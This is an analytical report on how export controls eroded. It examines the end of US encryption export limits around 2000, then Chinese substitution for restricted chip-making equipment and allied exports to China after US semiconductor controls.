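Allies did agree to some limits on exports. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had been able to export mass-market encryption software of any strength without review, but in December 1998 they agreed to control such software above 64 bits. They also removed controls on all encryption products of 56 bits or less. Reinsch presented this as a success and told the Senate that "export control policies without a multilateral approach have little chance of success". But the agreement let each government decide which exports to approve and did not commit any of them to key recovery.

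The condition also made American products less attractive, including those without key recovery. In September 1998 a group advising the President's Export Council reported that foreign governments and security companies often told customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. In the terms used earlier, the condition reduced *v* as well as adding a cost. A group of cryptographers and computer scientists also warned that key recovery would create a new route for intruders and make systems more expensive.

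Reinsch gave the Senate a different explanation for the retreat. He said officials had learned from the plans that there were many ways to give the authorities access, and that some ordinary products already did so. With many routers, firewalls and private networks, a company's own administrator could recover the messages without any outside agent. The government made these "recoverable" products easier to export in 128-bit versions. This accommodated existing business practice more than it changed it, although the government still got some of the access it wanted.

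In September 1999 the administration announced that it would give up the limits on key length too, and the new rules came out on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength to non-government customers in all but a few countries, and retail products to most foreign governments. By October they could sell almost any encryption product to customers in the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they notified the bureau. The reviews and some reporting requirements remained.

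### Counting foreign products

The most quoted evidence of foreign competition is *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, a George Washington University survey by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999). They found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier version had found in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139. Germany's count had risen from 76 to 104 and Japan's from 6 to 18.

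The researchers started with the database from the earlier survey, which a security company called Trusted Information Systems had run since 1993. They asked for new entries through internet newsgroups and mailing lists, searched trade magazines, and found most of the new products through web search engines. Some of the increase may therefore reflect better searching, as more companies put up websites. The researchers also did not update the count of American products, which had been 963 in 1997, so the number of American products could have grown faster than the number of foreign ones.

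Americans for Computer Privacy, the lobby group that wanted the controls lifted, paid for part of the work. Balenson worked for a laboratory owned by Network Associates, an American company that sold encryption software. The people involved therefore had good reasons to look hard for foreign products, though this doesn't make the count wrong.

Only 167 of the 805 products definitely used strong encryption, meaning methods with keys longer than the 56-bit standard. Those 167 matter most, because by mid-1999 American companies could already export 56-bit products nearly everywhere. Some of the others competed with American goods on price or features, but their encryption was no stronger than what a customer could get from an American supplier.

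Hoffman and colleagues judged the foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average, based on those that Balenson's laboratory had obtained over the years. In 1996 Trusted Information Systems had physical copies of fewer than 10 per cent of the products in its survey and brochures for the rest. The National Research Council committee found serious weaknesses just by reading some of the foreign brochures and manuals. One British product accepted a single-character key, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" supplied by the maker. The committee had no reason to think that specialised American security products were any better. A long list of products is therefore a poor measure of how much protection people could buy.

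The effect on sales is even harder to establish. The committee could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100. The total was several hundred million dollars a year if it included only specialised security products, and tens of billions if it included all the hardware and software that might contain encryption. When a customer rejected a word processor because of its weak encryption, the seller lost the price of the whole program, but customers rarely told losing bidders the reasons for their choice.

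Individual companies are more informative, and Brokat is the clearest case of a control creating a competitor. The advisory group to the President's Export Council described Brokat as a German company, founded in 1994, that could offer banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in a tenth of its revenue or less, so the export rules had helped it enter a much larger business than encryption.

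Other companies in the survey fit that story less well. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that added 128-bit encryption to browsers limited to 40 bits, so its customers kept their American browsers and added foreign encryption to them. Check Point, an Israeli company, led the world market for firewalls in 1997 with a 23 per cent share. But 45 per cent of its revenue in early 1999 came from the United States, where customers could buy American encryption of any strength, so the export rules can't explain much of that success.

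### From "small" to "growing"

The Commerce Department had to report to Congress each year on whether its foreign policy controls were likely to work. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) stated that the number of countries able to produce highly sophisticated encryption "is small". That report came out about half a year after the university survey had found products from 35 countries. The bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) changed the wording to "is growing", but added that the growth was mostly in countries that shared American security concerns, and that a core group of companies still supplied much of the world's encryption.

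Both reports concluded that the controls could be "very effective". Officials needed to reach roughly that conclusion to justify keeping any controls, so it is weak evidence about the market. The change of wording is more informative because it went against the department's interest. But it came a year after the main relaxation, when admitting to foreign competition had become much easier, so we can't tell from the wording whether capability spread during 2000 or officials had stopped denying that it had already spread.

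According to the reports, in the 1999 financial year the government approved 1,517 of 1,749 applications for encryption exports, worth about $3.7 billion, and denied only 20. The next year applications fell by 37 per cent, mainly because more products no longer needed a licence. The low number of denials is a poor measure of the rules' burden, because companies had told the National Research Council's committee that they didn't apply when early conversations with officials suggested that the answer would be no.

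### Substitutes, copying or politics

Foreign substitutes probably helped end the controls, but the timing suggests that they were not enough on their own. The earlier survey had counted 656 foreign products by the end of 1997, but under the 1996 order, officials did not have to relax controls because of foreign competition. The government kept the main limits on key length for nearly three years after that order. Congress heard the university survey's results on 10 June 1999, the same day Reinsch testified, and the administration announced its retreat three months later. George Washington University's project page, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, describes the survey as "arguably leading to changes" in the rules. That is plausible, because the survey gave companies a striking number to use in a campaign they were already running.

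A more basic weakness was that anyone could copy a program perfectly and send it abroad in minutes, whereas a satellite is hard to smuggle. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and someone else posted it on the internet. The Justice Department investigated him for several years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. Network Associates later bought his company and announced in March 1998 that a Swiss company had written its own version of PGP from the specifications in a printed book that was legal to export. A Dutch company sold the result under the PGP name, with 128-bit keys and no key recovery.

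The government found it hard to draw a sensible line between what could and couldn't be exported. It allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a book containing the text of encryption programs, but not of a disk with the same text. The National Research Council's committee reported both the usual joke, that officials must think terrorists can't type, and the official reasoning, that retyping a program takes effort and introduces mistakes.

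For anyone determined to have strong encryption, then, *s* was close to *v* well before 1996. But most people used whatever came with their browser or email program, and companies were reluctant to rely on free software that nobody supported. The controls could still affect those users, the ones intelligence agencies wanted to keep from encrypting everything. People had been copying strong encryption since the early 1990s, so copying doesn't explain why the controls ended in 2000 and not several years earlier.

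Domestic politics fits the date better. In 1999, a bill to relax the controls had 257 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, a clear majority. But five committees approved five different versions, and those from the Armed Services and Intelligence committees would have given the president more power to restrict exports. Congress never passed the bill, but the administration had to consider that some version might pass. By changing the rules itself, it kept the reviews and the power to tighten the controls again.

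Lawsuits over the narrower issue of publishing code added to the pressure on the government. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the Constitution protects source code as speech, and in May 1999 an appeals court upheld a ruling in his favour. The government asked the court to reconsider, and judges in two other cases had sided with the government, so the law was unsettled. A government defeat would not necessarily have freed Microsoft to export finished products. The cases' influence is easiest to see in the January 2000 rules, which largely freed source code that its authors published without charging royalties, although complaints about an earlier draft may have been enough to produce that change.

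On this evidence, pressure from American companies and their supporters in Congress best explains why the controls ended when they did. Foreign products made the companies' complaints more convincing, and copying made the policy look futile. But American firms still led the market when the government gave up, and not every buyer had an equally good alternative. The government therefore still had leverage, but pressure at home had made the controls too hard to maintain.

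### The market after 2000

The evidence for CSIS's claim that foreign companies were displacing American software makers is mostly a few cases such as Brokat. In a 1998 report, the Economic Strategy Institute predicted that the existing policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002, counting lost growth in other industries. The policy changed before anyone could test that prediction.

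Reliable figures for American companies' share of the encryption market after 2000 are hard to find, partly because most people now get encryption as part of their operating system, browser or phone. American companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate those products. The National Research Council's committee had feared that foreign software would become so embedded in customers' systems that American companies could not win them back. That did not happen on a large scale. Either the government relaxed the rules in time or the American lead was too large for weak encryption to overcome, and we can't tell which from the record.

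Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the count 17 years later in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016) and found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Schneier, whose book officials had cleared for export without its disk, was by then arguing against new proposals for compulsory back doors.

| | Foreign products | American products | Foreign share of the count |
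|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 41% |
| May 1999 | 805 | not updated | unknown |
| 2016 | 546 | 319 | 63% |

The table is weak evidence that American companies lost their lead. Schneier and colleagues found that very few products from the 1999 survey remained, so the two surveys covered largely different products, and different people did the searching. The foreign share rose even though the foreign count fell, because the American count fell much further. This happened over a period in which the strictest controls were mostly absent, so the controls are an unlikely cause of most of the increase.

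According to Help Net Security's *Government-mandated crypto backdoors are pointless, says report*, 44 per cent of the foreign products in 2016 were free. A market-share figure based on sales would leave these out, although they may be good substitutes for a user who wants to avoid an American condition.

Foreign sellers had also changed how they advertised. In 1999 some told customers that American products involved red tape and might have weak encryption. The 2016 survey, as quoted by the Daily Dot, found that foreign marketing material "rarely mentioned" the possibility of an American back door, even though Edward Snowden had disclosed American surveillance three years earlier. Schneier predicted that sellers in countries such as Finland would make "a big deal" of back doors if American law ever required them.

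## Chip-making equipment: fast substitution in some tools and almost none in others

Chinese companies have quickly replaced foreign machines in several steps of chip-making, although these machines are much harder to copy than encryption programs and factories rely on the manufacturers for parts and repairs long after buying them. They have made almost no progress in lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern, even though China has been unable to buy the best lithography machines since 2019.

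### The machines

A chip factory starts with a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. Deposition tools coat the wafer with a thin film. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating. Etching tools cut the printed pattern into the film, and cleaning tools strip off the rest of the coating. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, a step called doping. Polishing tools flatten the wafer for the next layer, and inspection tools check for defects and misaligned layers. The factory repeats these steps many times and may polish the same wafer dozens of times.

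A chip factory needs all of these machines. A country with excellent polishing tools but no lithography machines can't make chips using only its own equipment, so its average progress across all tools is a poor guide to how much leverage foreign suppliers still have.

Lithography machines differ mainly in the light they use. A deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine can use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). An "immersion" DUV machine adds a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to focus the light more finely. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so it can print more difficult patterns in fewer steps. A factory can print finer patterns with an immersion machine by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass adds a risk of misaligning the pattern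 or introducing a defect.

### From ZTE to the controls on machines

The United States was limiting China's access to chip-making tools long before 2018. Allen's CSIS paper describes a "sliding scale" under which China could buy better equipment as the world's best tools improved, but only equipment some years behind them. These earlier limits make it harder to compare the periods before and after the recent controls.

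The April 2018 ban on sales to ZTE covered chips rather than chip-making machines. The Commerce Department said the company had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within three months, the threat of losing American chips had led ZTE to agree to pay a $1 billion fine, replace its leadership and accept compliance monitors chosen by the department, and Washington lifted the ban that July. Pony Ma, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said in May that the incident had also shown that advanced mobile payments were not enough without phones, chips and operating systems.

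Controls on the machines followed:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | The Dutch government, under American pressure, cancelled the licence for SMIC's EUV machine |
| December 2020 | The Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, blocking American tools needed only for chips of the 10-nanometre generation or better |
| October 2022 | The United States restricted equipment for advanced chips across China and limited the help that American citizens could give |
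| 2023 | Japan put 23 types of equipment under control, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines |
| December 2024 | The United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chip-making equipment and listed Hwatsing, China's leading maker of polishing tools |

These controls were unilateral at first, and allies had joined by 2023, but some good machines remained on sale. In mid-2026, Chinese factories could still buy an older ASML immersion model under Dutch rules, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). The MATCH Act, which was still a bill in Congress in August 2026, would end these sales. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) describes the bill as banning both sales and servicing of immersion machines for five Chinese companies.

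### What share of the market Chinese firms have

The best comparison of different tools is *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It gives Chinese firms' share of world sales in 2025. For several tools, *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), a report for Bernstein, also estimates Chinese firms' share of China's own purchases.

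| Tool | Chinese firms' share of world sales, 2025 | Chinese firms' share of China's purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% | no figure |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | 31% (dry etching only) |
| Deposition | 9.8% | 27% |
| Ion implantation | up 2.8 points in a year | 13% (all doping tools) |
| Inspection and measurement | no figure | 10% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | among the lowest |

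Chinese firms gained the most world share in 2025 in ion implanters (2.8 percentage points) and deposition tools (2.4 points), although they had lost ground in implanters over the previous five years. They lost some share in 2025 in all the main categories of equipment for assembling, testing and packaging finished chips.

An earlier CSET analysis, from July 2025, found that Chinese firms' share of the deposition market rose from 2 to 7 per cent in the five years to 2024, while their share of etching and cleaning rose from under 3 to almost 9 per cent. The gains were mostly in less demanding tools. In atomic layer deposition, which builds films atom by atom for the most advanced chips, Chinese firms still had less than 1 per cent of the market in 2024.

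Some of the Chinese share came from buying a foreign company. In 2024, China tied with Japan as the top supplier of dry stripping tools, a small category of cleaning equipment, with 35 per cent of the market. Most of China's share belonged to Mattson Technology, a US-based company that a Beijing investment firm bought in 2016.

CSET's figures rely on revenue that companies report to a market research firm. They leave out tools that a corporate group makes only for its own use, so they may miss much of what Huawei is doing. They also don't show where each tool was sold, so the rise in Chinese toolmakers' world share could have come from sales at home or abroad. Other data suggest that it came mostly from sales at home.

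### Where the 35 per cent figure comes from

Chinese toolmakers have a much smaller share of the world market than of the Chinese market, where their share is known as the localisation rate. For 2023, Allen put their world share at 3.2 per cent and the localisation rate at 9.6 per cent. These figures are consistent if factories in China bought about a third of the world's equipment and Chinese toolmakers sold mostly to them. Bernstein put the localisation rate that year at 15 per cent, more than 50 per cent higher than Allen's estimate.

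They differ even more for 2025:

| Source of the estimate | Earlier rate | Rate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 16% in 2024 | 21% |
| MIR, a research company | 10% in 2021 | 21% |
| Soochow Securities, a Chinese broker | 13% in 2017 | 22% (forecast) |
| Yole Group, a market research firm | 8% in 2021 | 23.2% |
| JW Insights, by money spent | no figure | 23% |
| JW Insights, by tools installed | 25% in 2024 | 35% |
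| China Semiconductor Industry Association | 25% in 2024 | 35% |

The MIR figures, which cover only wafer-processing tools, appear in Xinzhixun's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Japanese newspaper report. Zhou and Li (2026) wrote the Soochow report, and Yole published its estimate in *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*.

The published reports of the 35 per cent figure probably all repeat a single estimate. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reported it in September. A day earlier, the South Korean newspaper ETNews had attributed it to JW Insights, a Chinese chip-analysis firm, in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (2026). But TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) had already reported the same rise, from 25 to 35 per cent, in January.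 TrendForce took it from a Taiwanese newspaper, which took it from a Chinese news site, which cited the industry association. The accounting firm Deloitte's Chinese branch also uses 35 per cent, as Financial News reports in *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026).

JW Insights has two rates for the same year because, ETNews explains, they measure different things. The 23 per cent is a share of the money Chinese factories spent on new equipment, while the 35 per cent is a share of the machines in those factories. The two rates would be consistent if the average Chinese machine cost about 55 per cent as much as the average foreign one. That is plausible, because nearly all the lithography machines, which are the most expensive, are foreign.

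A rough check against world sales also suggests that 35 per cent can't be a share of spending. The industry body SEMI puts world equipment sales in 2025 at $135 billion, and Xinzhixun reports SEMI's figure for China as $49.3 billion, or about 37 per cent. If Chinese firms had won 35 per cent of that spending, they would have had nearly 13 per cent of the world market without exporting anything. Dohmen and Feldgoise find a lower share even in polishing, the strongest Chinese category. The Bernstein estimates fit much better. Bernstein estimates that Chinese firms won 27 per cent of China's spending on deposition tools, which would give them about 10 per cent of world sales, close to the 9.8 per cent that Dohmen and Feldgoise find.

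The 35 per cent more likely counts only the tools that factories installed in 2025. ETNews treats it as a share of all the tools in Chinese factories, which is also doubtful. Suppose Chinese tools made up 25 per cent of the stock at the end of 2024 and half of the tools added in 2025. For the Chinese share to reach 35 per cent, the stock would have had to grow by two-thirds in one year, unless factories also scrapped a lot of foreign tools.

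Rates for individual tools can mislead even more. TrendForce repeats an estimate that domestic firms have replaced 18 per cent of lithography equipment. But a 0.2 per cent share of world sales would be only about half a per cent of China's purchases, if China's share of lithography spending is similar to its share of all equipment spending. TrendForce also reports that state-backed bodies placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography tools and components in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan in total, or an average of about 2 million yuan (less than $300,000) each. An immersion machine from ASML costs tens of millions of dollars, so most of the orders must have been for parts or much simpler equipment.

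### How factories change their tools

A factory first tries a new machine alongside proven ones, because a fault can spoil wafers that have already been through hundreds of steps. Hwatsing reported that SMIC, Yangtze Memory, CXMT and another chipmaker, Hua Hong, were using its polishing tools and that this was helping its research. Once a machine proves reliable, the factory can order more. According to TrendForce, Naura had supplied more than 60 per cent of the furnaces for two heating steps on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines, and Piotech had raised its share of one type of deposition tool on Yangtze Memory's lines from 15 to 30 per cent.

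By the end of 2025, the Chinese government was also requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production capacity from domestic suppliers. It has not published the rule, but TrendForce's sources describe it as a condition for approving expansion plans. TrendForce also reports that the government wants domestic firms to supply 70 per cent of the equipment for older generations of chips by 2027.

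Because of these quotas, the recent rise in localisation may overstate how well China could manage without foreign tools. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that nine of ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, by between 13.9 and 49.1 per cent. Their gross margins mostly did not improve, and the two largest jumps in profit came mainly from sources other than equipment sales. Perhaps the firms were cutting prices to win orders, or were still learning to make their newer machines cheaply.

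Yangtze Memory began a campaign to replace American tools in 2019, before any significant control applied to it, and formed several partnerships with Chinese toolmakers as part of that effort. Seven years later, it plans to buy up to 70 per cent of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers, according to Wang (2026), in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*. That is a much larger share than at its existing factories. But the company's advanced memory still depends on foreign equipment, as Li (2026) notes in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*. Few companies have had a stronger motive or an earlier start, so a typical advanced factory would probably need more than seven years to get this far.

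Factories also tried to remove American involvement without giving up foreign machines. Industry sources told Allen that Chinese customers were asking toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

While factories were testing Chinese tools, they were also buying as many foreign ones as they could. In every year from 2016 to 2024, the three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere. In July 2024 the heads of the toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to absorb what they had bought. Some of the machines were probably still waiting to be installed. Lin and colleagues found that the Chinese revenue of KLA, an American maker of inspection tools, grew by an average of 28 per cent a year from 2018 to 2024 and then fell in 2025.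 ASML's Chinese revenue followed a similar pattern. Both companies had very little Chinese competition, so Lin and colleagues conclude that customers had brought some purchases forward.

A stockpile is a temporary substitute, because a factory with spare machines loses little at first from a ban on new ones. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's well-known 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines that Chinese companies bought before the restrictions took effect. But stockpiled machines wear out. A government that wanted to put pressure on existing factories as well as new ones would also have to restrict spare parts and repairs.

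### The targets of Made in China 2025

Allen lists five of the goals for chip-making equipment in the Made in China 2025 technical roadmap, published in September 2015. They give a rough idea of Beijing's ambitions before the ZTE ban.

| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms supply 50% of equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips | Before 2020 | Almost certainly missed |
| Chinese firms supply 50% of 90-nanometre lithography machines | Before 2020 | Almost certainly missed |
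| Chinese firms supply 30% of equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips | Before 2025 | Probably missed |
| China produces immersion DUV machines | Before 2025 | Production reportedly began in July 2026 |
| China produces EUV machines | Before 2030 | A prototype exists |

Nobody seems to publish localisation rates for each generation of chips, so the first three results are inferences. Yole and MIR estimate that Chinese firms supplied only 8 to 10 per cent of all China's equipment in 2021, so they are very unlikely to have supplied half of it for such a broad group of chips a year or two earlier. In 2024 Allen found that Chinese firms were still selling almost entirely to factories making older kinds of chips, so the 30 per cent target for the 20- to 14-nanometre range also looks out of reach.

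TrendForce's headline about China beating its 2025 target refers to a different goal, a localisation rate of 30 per cent for all equipment. The roadmap's goal was also 30 per cent, but it was considerably harder to meet. So the controls did not bring China's toolmakers up to the government's original schedule. If that schedule was unrealistic, though, the controls might still have helped the toolmakers get further than they otherwise would have.

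### Why lithography is so hard

ASML is the only company that has developed a commercial EUV machine. Low and colleagues also put its share of the market for immersion machines, an older technology, at 98.7 per cent. Each EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers. While a Chinese firm entering the polishing business had to match one fairly simple machine, a firm entering lithography has to match ASML and also find or create suppliers of lenses, lasers and other parts that hardly anyone else makes.

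A machine that can print a pattern is still far from ready for use in a factory. ASML shipped its first EUV machine in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin commercial production with its EUV machines until 2019. Toolmakers and chipmakers spend such years finding out why machines stop or drift out of alignment. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase wrote in July 2026 that what matters for China's new immersion machines is yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers.

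The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, names Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as the maker of those machines. Two state-owned shareholders founded the company in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan. It has since absorbed teams from SMEE, China's established lithography firm, and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of a Huawei-backed toolmaker. The company reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Reuters' source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

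ASML makes about 130 such machines a year, according to James. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year, so even if Aishengna meets its plan for 2027, its machines would replace less than half of recent annual imports. They would matter more if foreign governments stopped all sales and repairs, because a factory with no other choice will use a slow and unreliable machine.

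Low and colleagues published their forecast about six weeks before the news about Aishengna. Working mainly from ASML's history, they expected Chinese immersion machines capable of 7-nanometre production to enter large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s, and EUV machines in the late 2030s. Five machines that still need testing don't contradict the forecast, but 20 working ones in 2027 would suggest that the mid-2030s date is too late. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis was already more optimistic, predicting in March 2026 that China would have entirely domestic DUV machines by 2030.

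News about EUV has been frequent but less substantial. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine that was still years from production. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing the technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). If China took as long as ASML to get from its first machine to commercial production, it would get there in about 2038. It might be quicker because, unlike ASML, it knows from the start which technical approach works, but it might be slower because it can't buy parts from any supplier it chooses, as ASML could.

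Also in October, Langdao Silex, a start-up in Shanghai, showed a prototype 15-watt EUV light source (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's machines needed about 250 watts to be fast enough for volume production. Langdao Silex promises a commercial product within three to five years. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Both forecasts could be right, because the light source is only one part of the machine.

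One of those experts, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggests that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Another, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, points out that state-backed projects have to show results and attract more funding. Ahn recalls that an earlier Chinese DUV machine caused similar excitement, but he has not heard of anyone using it for mass production.

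Langdao Silex says that 90 per cent of its components are Chinese. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that SMEE makes a similar claim about the key components of its wafer lithography machines, which SMEE says are moving into volume production. These percentages reveal little about how much the machines depend on foreign suppliers. If the other 10 per cent includes a lens or laser that only a foreign company can make, that company's government can still stop production.

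### Growth before and after the controls

If controls were the main cause of substitution, Chinese toolmakers should have begun gaining ground faster after 2018 or 2022. Few published estimates go back far enough to check. Zhou and Li's series does, and its localisation rate rises from 13 per cent in 2017 to 20 per cent in 2024, or only one percentage point a year. Yole's and MIR's series begin in 2021 and rise by nearly four and nearly three points a year. This faster rise does not show that progress sped up after 2021, because the difference may be due entirely to how each source counts. Joining these series to Zhou and Li's earlier figures would also imply that the localisation rate fell from 13 per cent in 2017 to 10 per cent or less in 2021.

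Stockpiling also distorts the rate, because early purchases of foreign machines first lower it and then raise it. China's total spending on equipment was almost the same in 2024 and 2025, at a little over $49 billion. Bernstein's rates, applied to those totals, imply that Chinese toolmakers' sales grew by about 30 per cent and their share rose by five points. If a fifth of the foreign machines bought in 2024 were for stock, the Chinese share without them would already have been about 19 per cent that year, and more than half of the next year's rise would disappear.

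Polishing tools give better evidence that controls had an effect. Chinese firms' share of the world market rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023, just after the broad American rules of October 2022. The timing fits the erosion argument well, although one company, Hwatsing, accounted for nearly all of the rise. But Hwatsing could not have developed a polishing machine and sold it to every large Chinese chipmaker in a year. The company grew out of research that Tsinghua University began in 2000, and the university's holding company and the Tianjin city government founded it in 2013. The controls probably made factories willing to buy a machine that already existed.

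Chinese factories had no comparable lithography machine ready to buy. They had at least as much reason to want one, since the restrictions on EUV came earlier than most of the others, but Chinese firms' share of the lithography market hardly changed between 2019 and 2024. A control can apparently speed up the adoption of a nearly finished substitute within a year or two, but has much less immediate effect when engineers still have to invent one.

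Etching tools show the same pattern. According to Lin and colleagues, American rules did not ban most dry etching tools, but Chinese firms supplied a larger share of China's purchases of etching tools than of deposition, doping or inspection tools. The strictness of the control is therefore a poor predictor of substitution, as Allen argued using earlier data. Fear of future controls may still have contributed to the substitution in etching.

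That fear also affected which foreign tools factories bought. In etching and deposition, the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research increased their revenue in China by 12 and 15 per cent a year from 2018 to 2024, while Japan's Tokyo Electron increased its revenue there by 25 per cent a year. Lin and colleagues infer that Chinese factories cared more about avoiding American suppliers than about buying from Chinese ones.

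Other changes would have helped Chinese toolmakers even without further controls. China's main chip investment fund had shifted toward toolmakers in its second phase, and by 2026 a worldwide equipment shortage was sending more customers to Chinese suppliers. A boom in memory chips added to their orders. The fund's shift, however, may itself have been partly a response to American policy.

In lithography, the controls may have mainly affected investment. Aishengna, founded ten months after the October 2022 rules, brought together teams that had been working separately. The rules plausibly helped to justify the money, but Beijing had been aiming for a domestic immersion machine since 2015. Even if the controls brought Aishengna's first machines forward by several years, the machines arrived about a year and a half after the original deadline, and chipmakers still don't know whether they work.

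## What allies and third countries do when one state acts alone

In 2023, Chinese chip factories that could not buy certain American machines could still order from the Netherlands and Japan, and they ordered a great deal. Such purchases from other suppliers reduce the controller's leverage over its target. Friendly countries may also build their own version of a technology in case the controller cuts them off next, and the controller then loses leverage over them too.

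### Who sold machines to China

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tries to measure how other countries' exports responded to American chip controls. It uses monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 and covers four rounds of controls between June 2020 and November 2023, excluding those that applied only to named companies. For each controlled product, it compares the change in exports to China with the change in exports of the same product to the rest of the world, and with the change in exports to China of chip-related products that Washington had not controlled. These comparisons remove the effects of a worldwide boom in one product or a general rise in trade with China.

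| Exporter | Change in exports of controlled chip-making equipment to China |
|---|---|
| European Union | up 139% |
| Singapore | up 94% |
| Japan | up 65% |
| South Korea and Malaysia | no clear change |
| Taiwan | down 38% |
| All of the above together | up 66% |
| United States | no clear change |

The 66 per cent rise was worth about $11.5 billion a year. The results for chips were different. American exports to China fell by 22 to 36 per cent, depending on the method, and other countries' exports showed no clear change on average.

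American equipment exports did not clearly fall (last row of the table), so it is hard to call all this backfilling. Chinese factories were buying more machines overall, and China's equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier. American firms lost market share during this boom, so foreign firms may have won some orders that would otherwise have gone to Americans. Factories were also stockpiling. A much larger increase followed the November 2023 controls (74 per cent) than the October 2022 controls (28 per cent), and Bonnet and colleagues think one reason is that Chinese buyers expected the Dutch and Japanese governments to tighten their own rules.

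Much of the European increase probably came from ASML's lithography machines, which have no American competitor, so those sales can't have replaced American ones. Customs data record where a machine was shipped from, not who owns the factory, so part of Singapore's increase may come from American toolmakers' overseas plants.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in demand for broader groups of products, the increase fell from 66 to 37 per cent, or a little over $6 billion on the same base. The trade categories are also too broad to separate the machines Washington had banned from those it had not. A later version of the study, *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), concludes that unilateral controls "may redirect supply chains rather than constrain them". The data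 support the narrower claim that the controls did not reduce the total value of the machines China bought abroad.

Taiwan is the exception. Its exports of controlled chips to China also fell by 26 per cent, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with American companies and to the foreign direct product rule. If they are right, one government's rule can work almost like a joint control wherever it applies to foreign factories.

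### Sales to companies on American lists

In October 2025 the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published figures that avoid the problem of factory location. It had obtained sales data from the five largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Their sales to China totalled $38 billion in 2024, or 39 per cent of their revenue.

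The committee looked at sales to Chinese companies that were on an American restricted list at the time of sale. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American firms' sales to such companies fell by 56 per cent, to $786 million. Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively.

These figures imply that the American firms lost about $1 billion of annual sales while the two foreign firms gained at least $2.8 billion. Even if foreign machines replaced every lost American sale, that would explain at most slightly more than a third of the foreign gain. ASML, which hardly competes with American firms, made most of the foreign sales. Tokyo Electron competes with them directly, but its total sales to these companies in 2024 were only slightly larger than the American loss.

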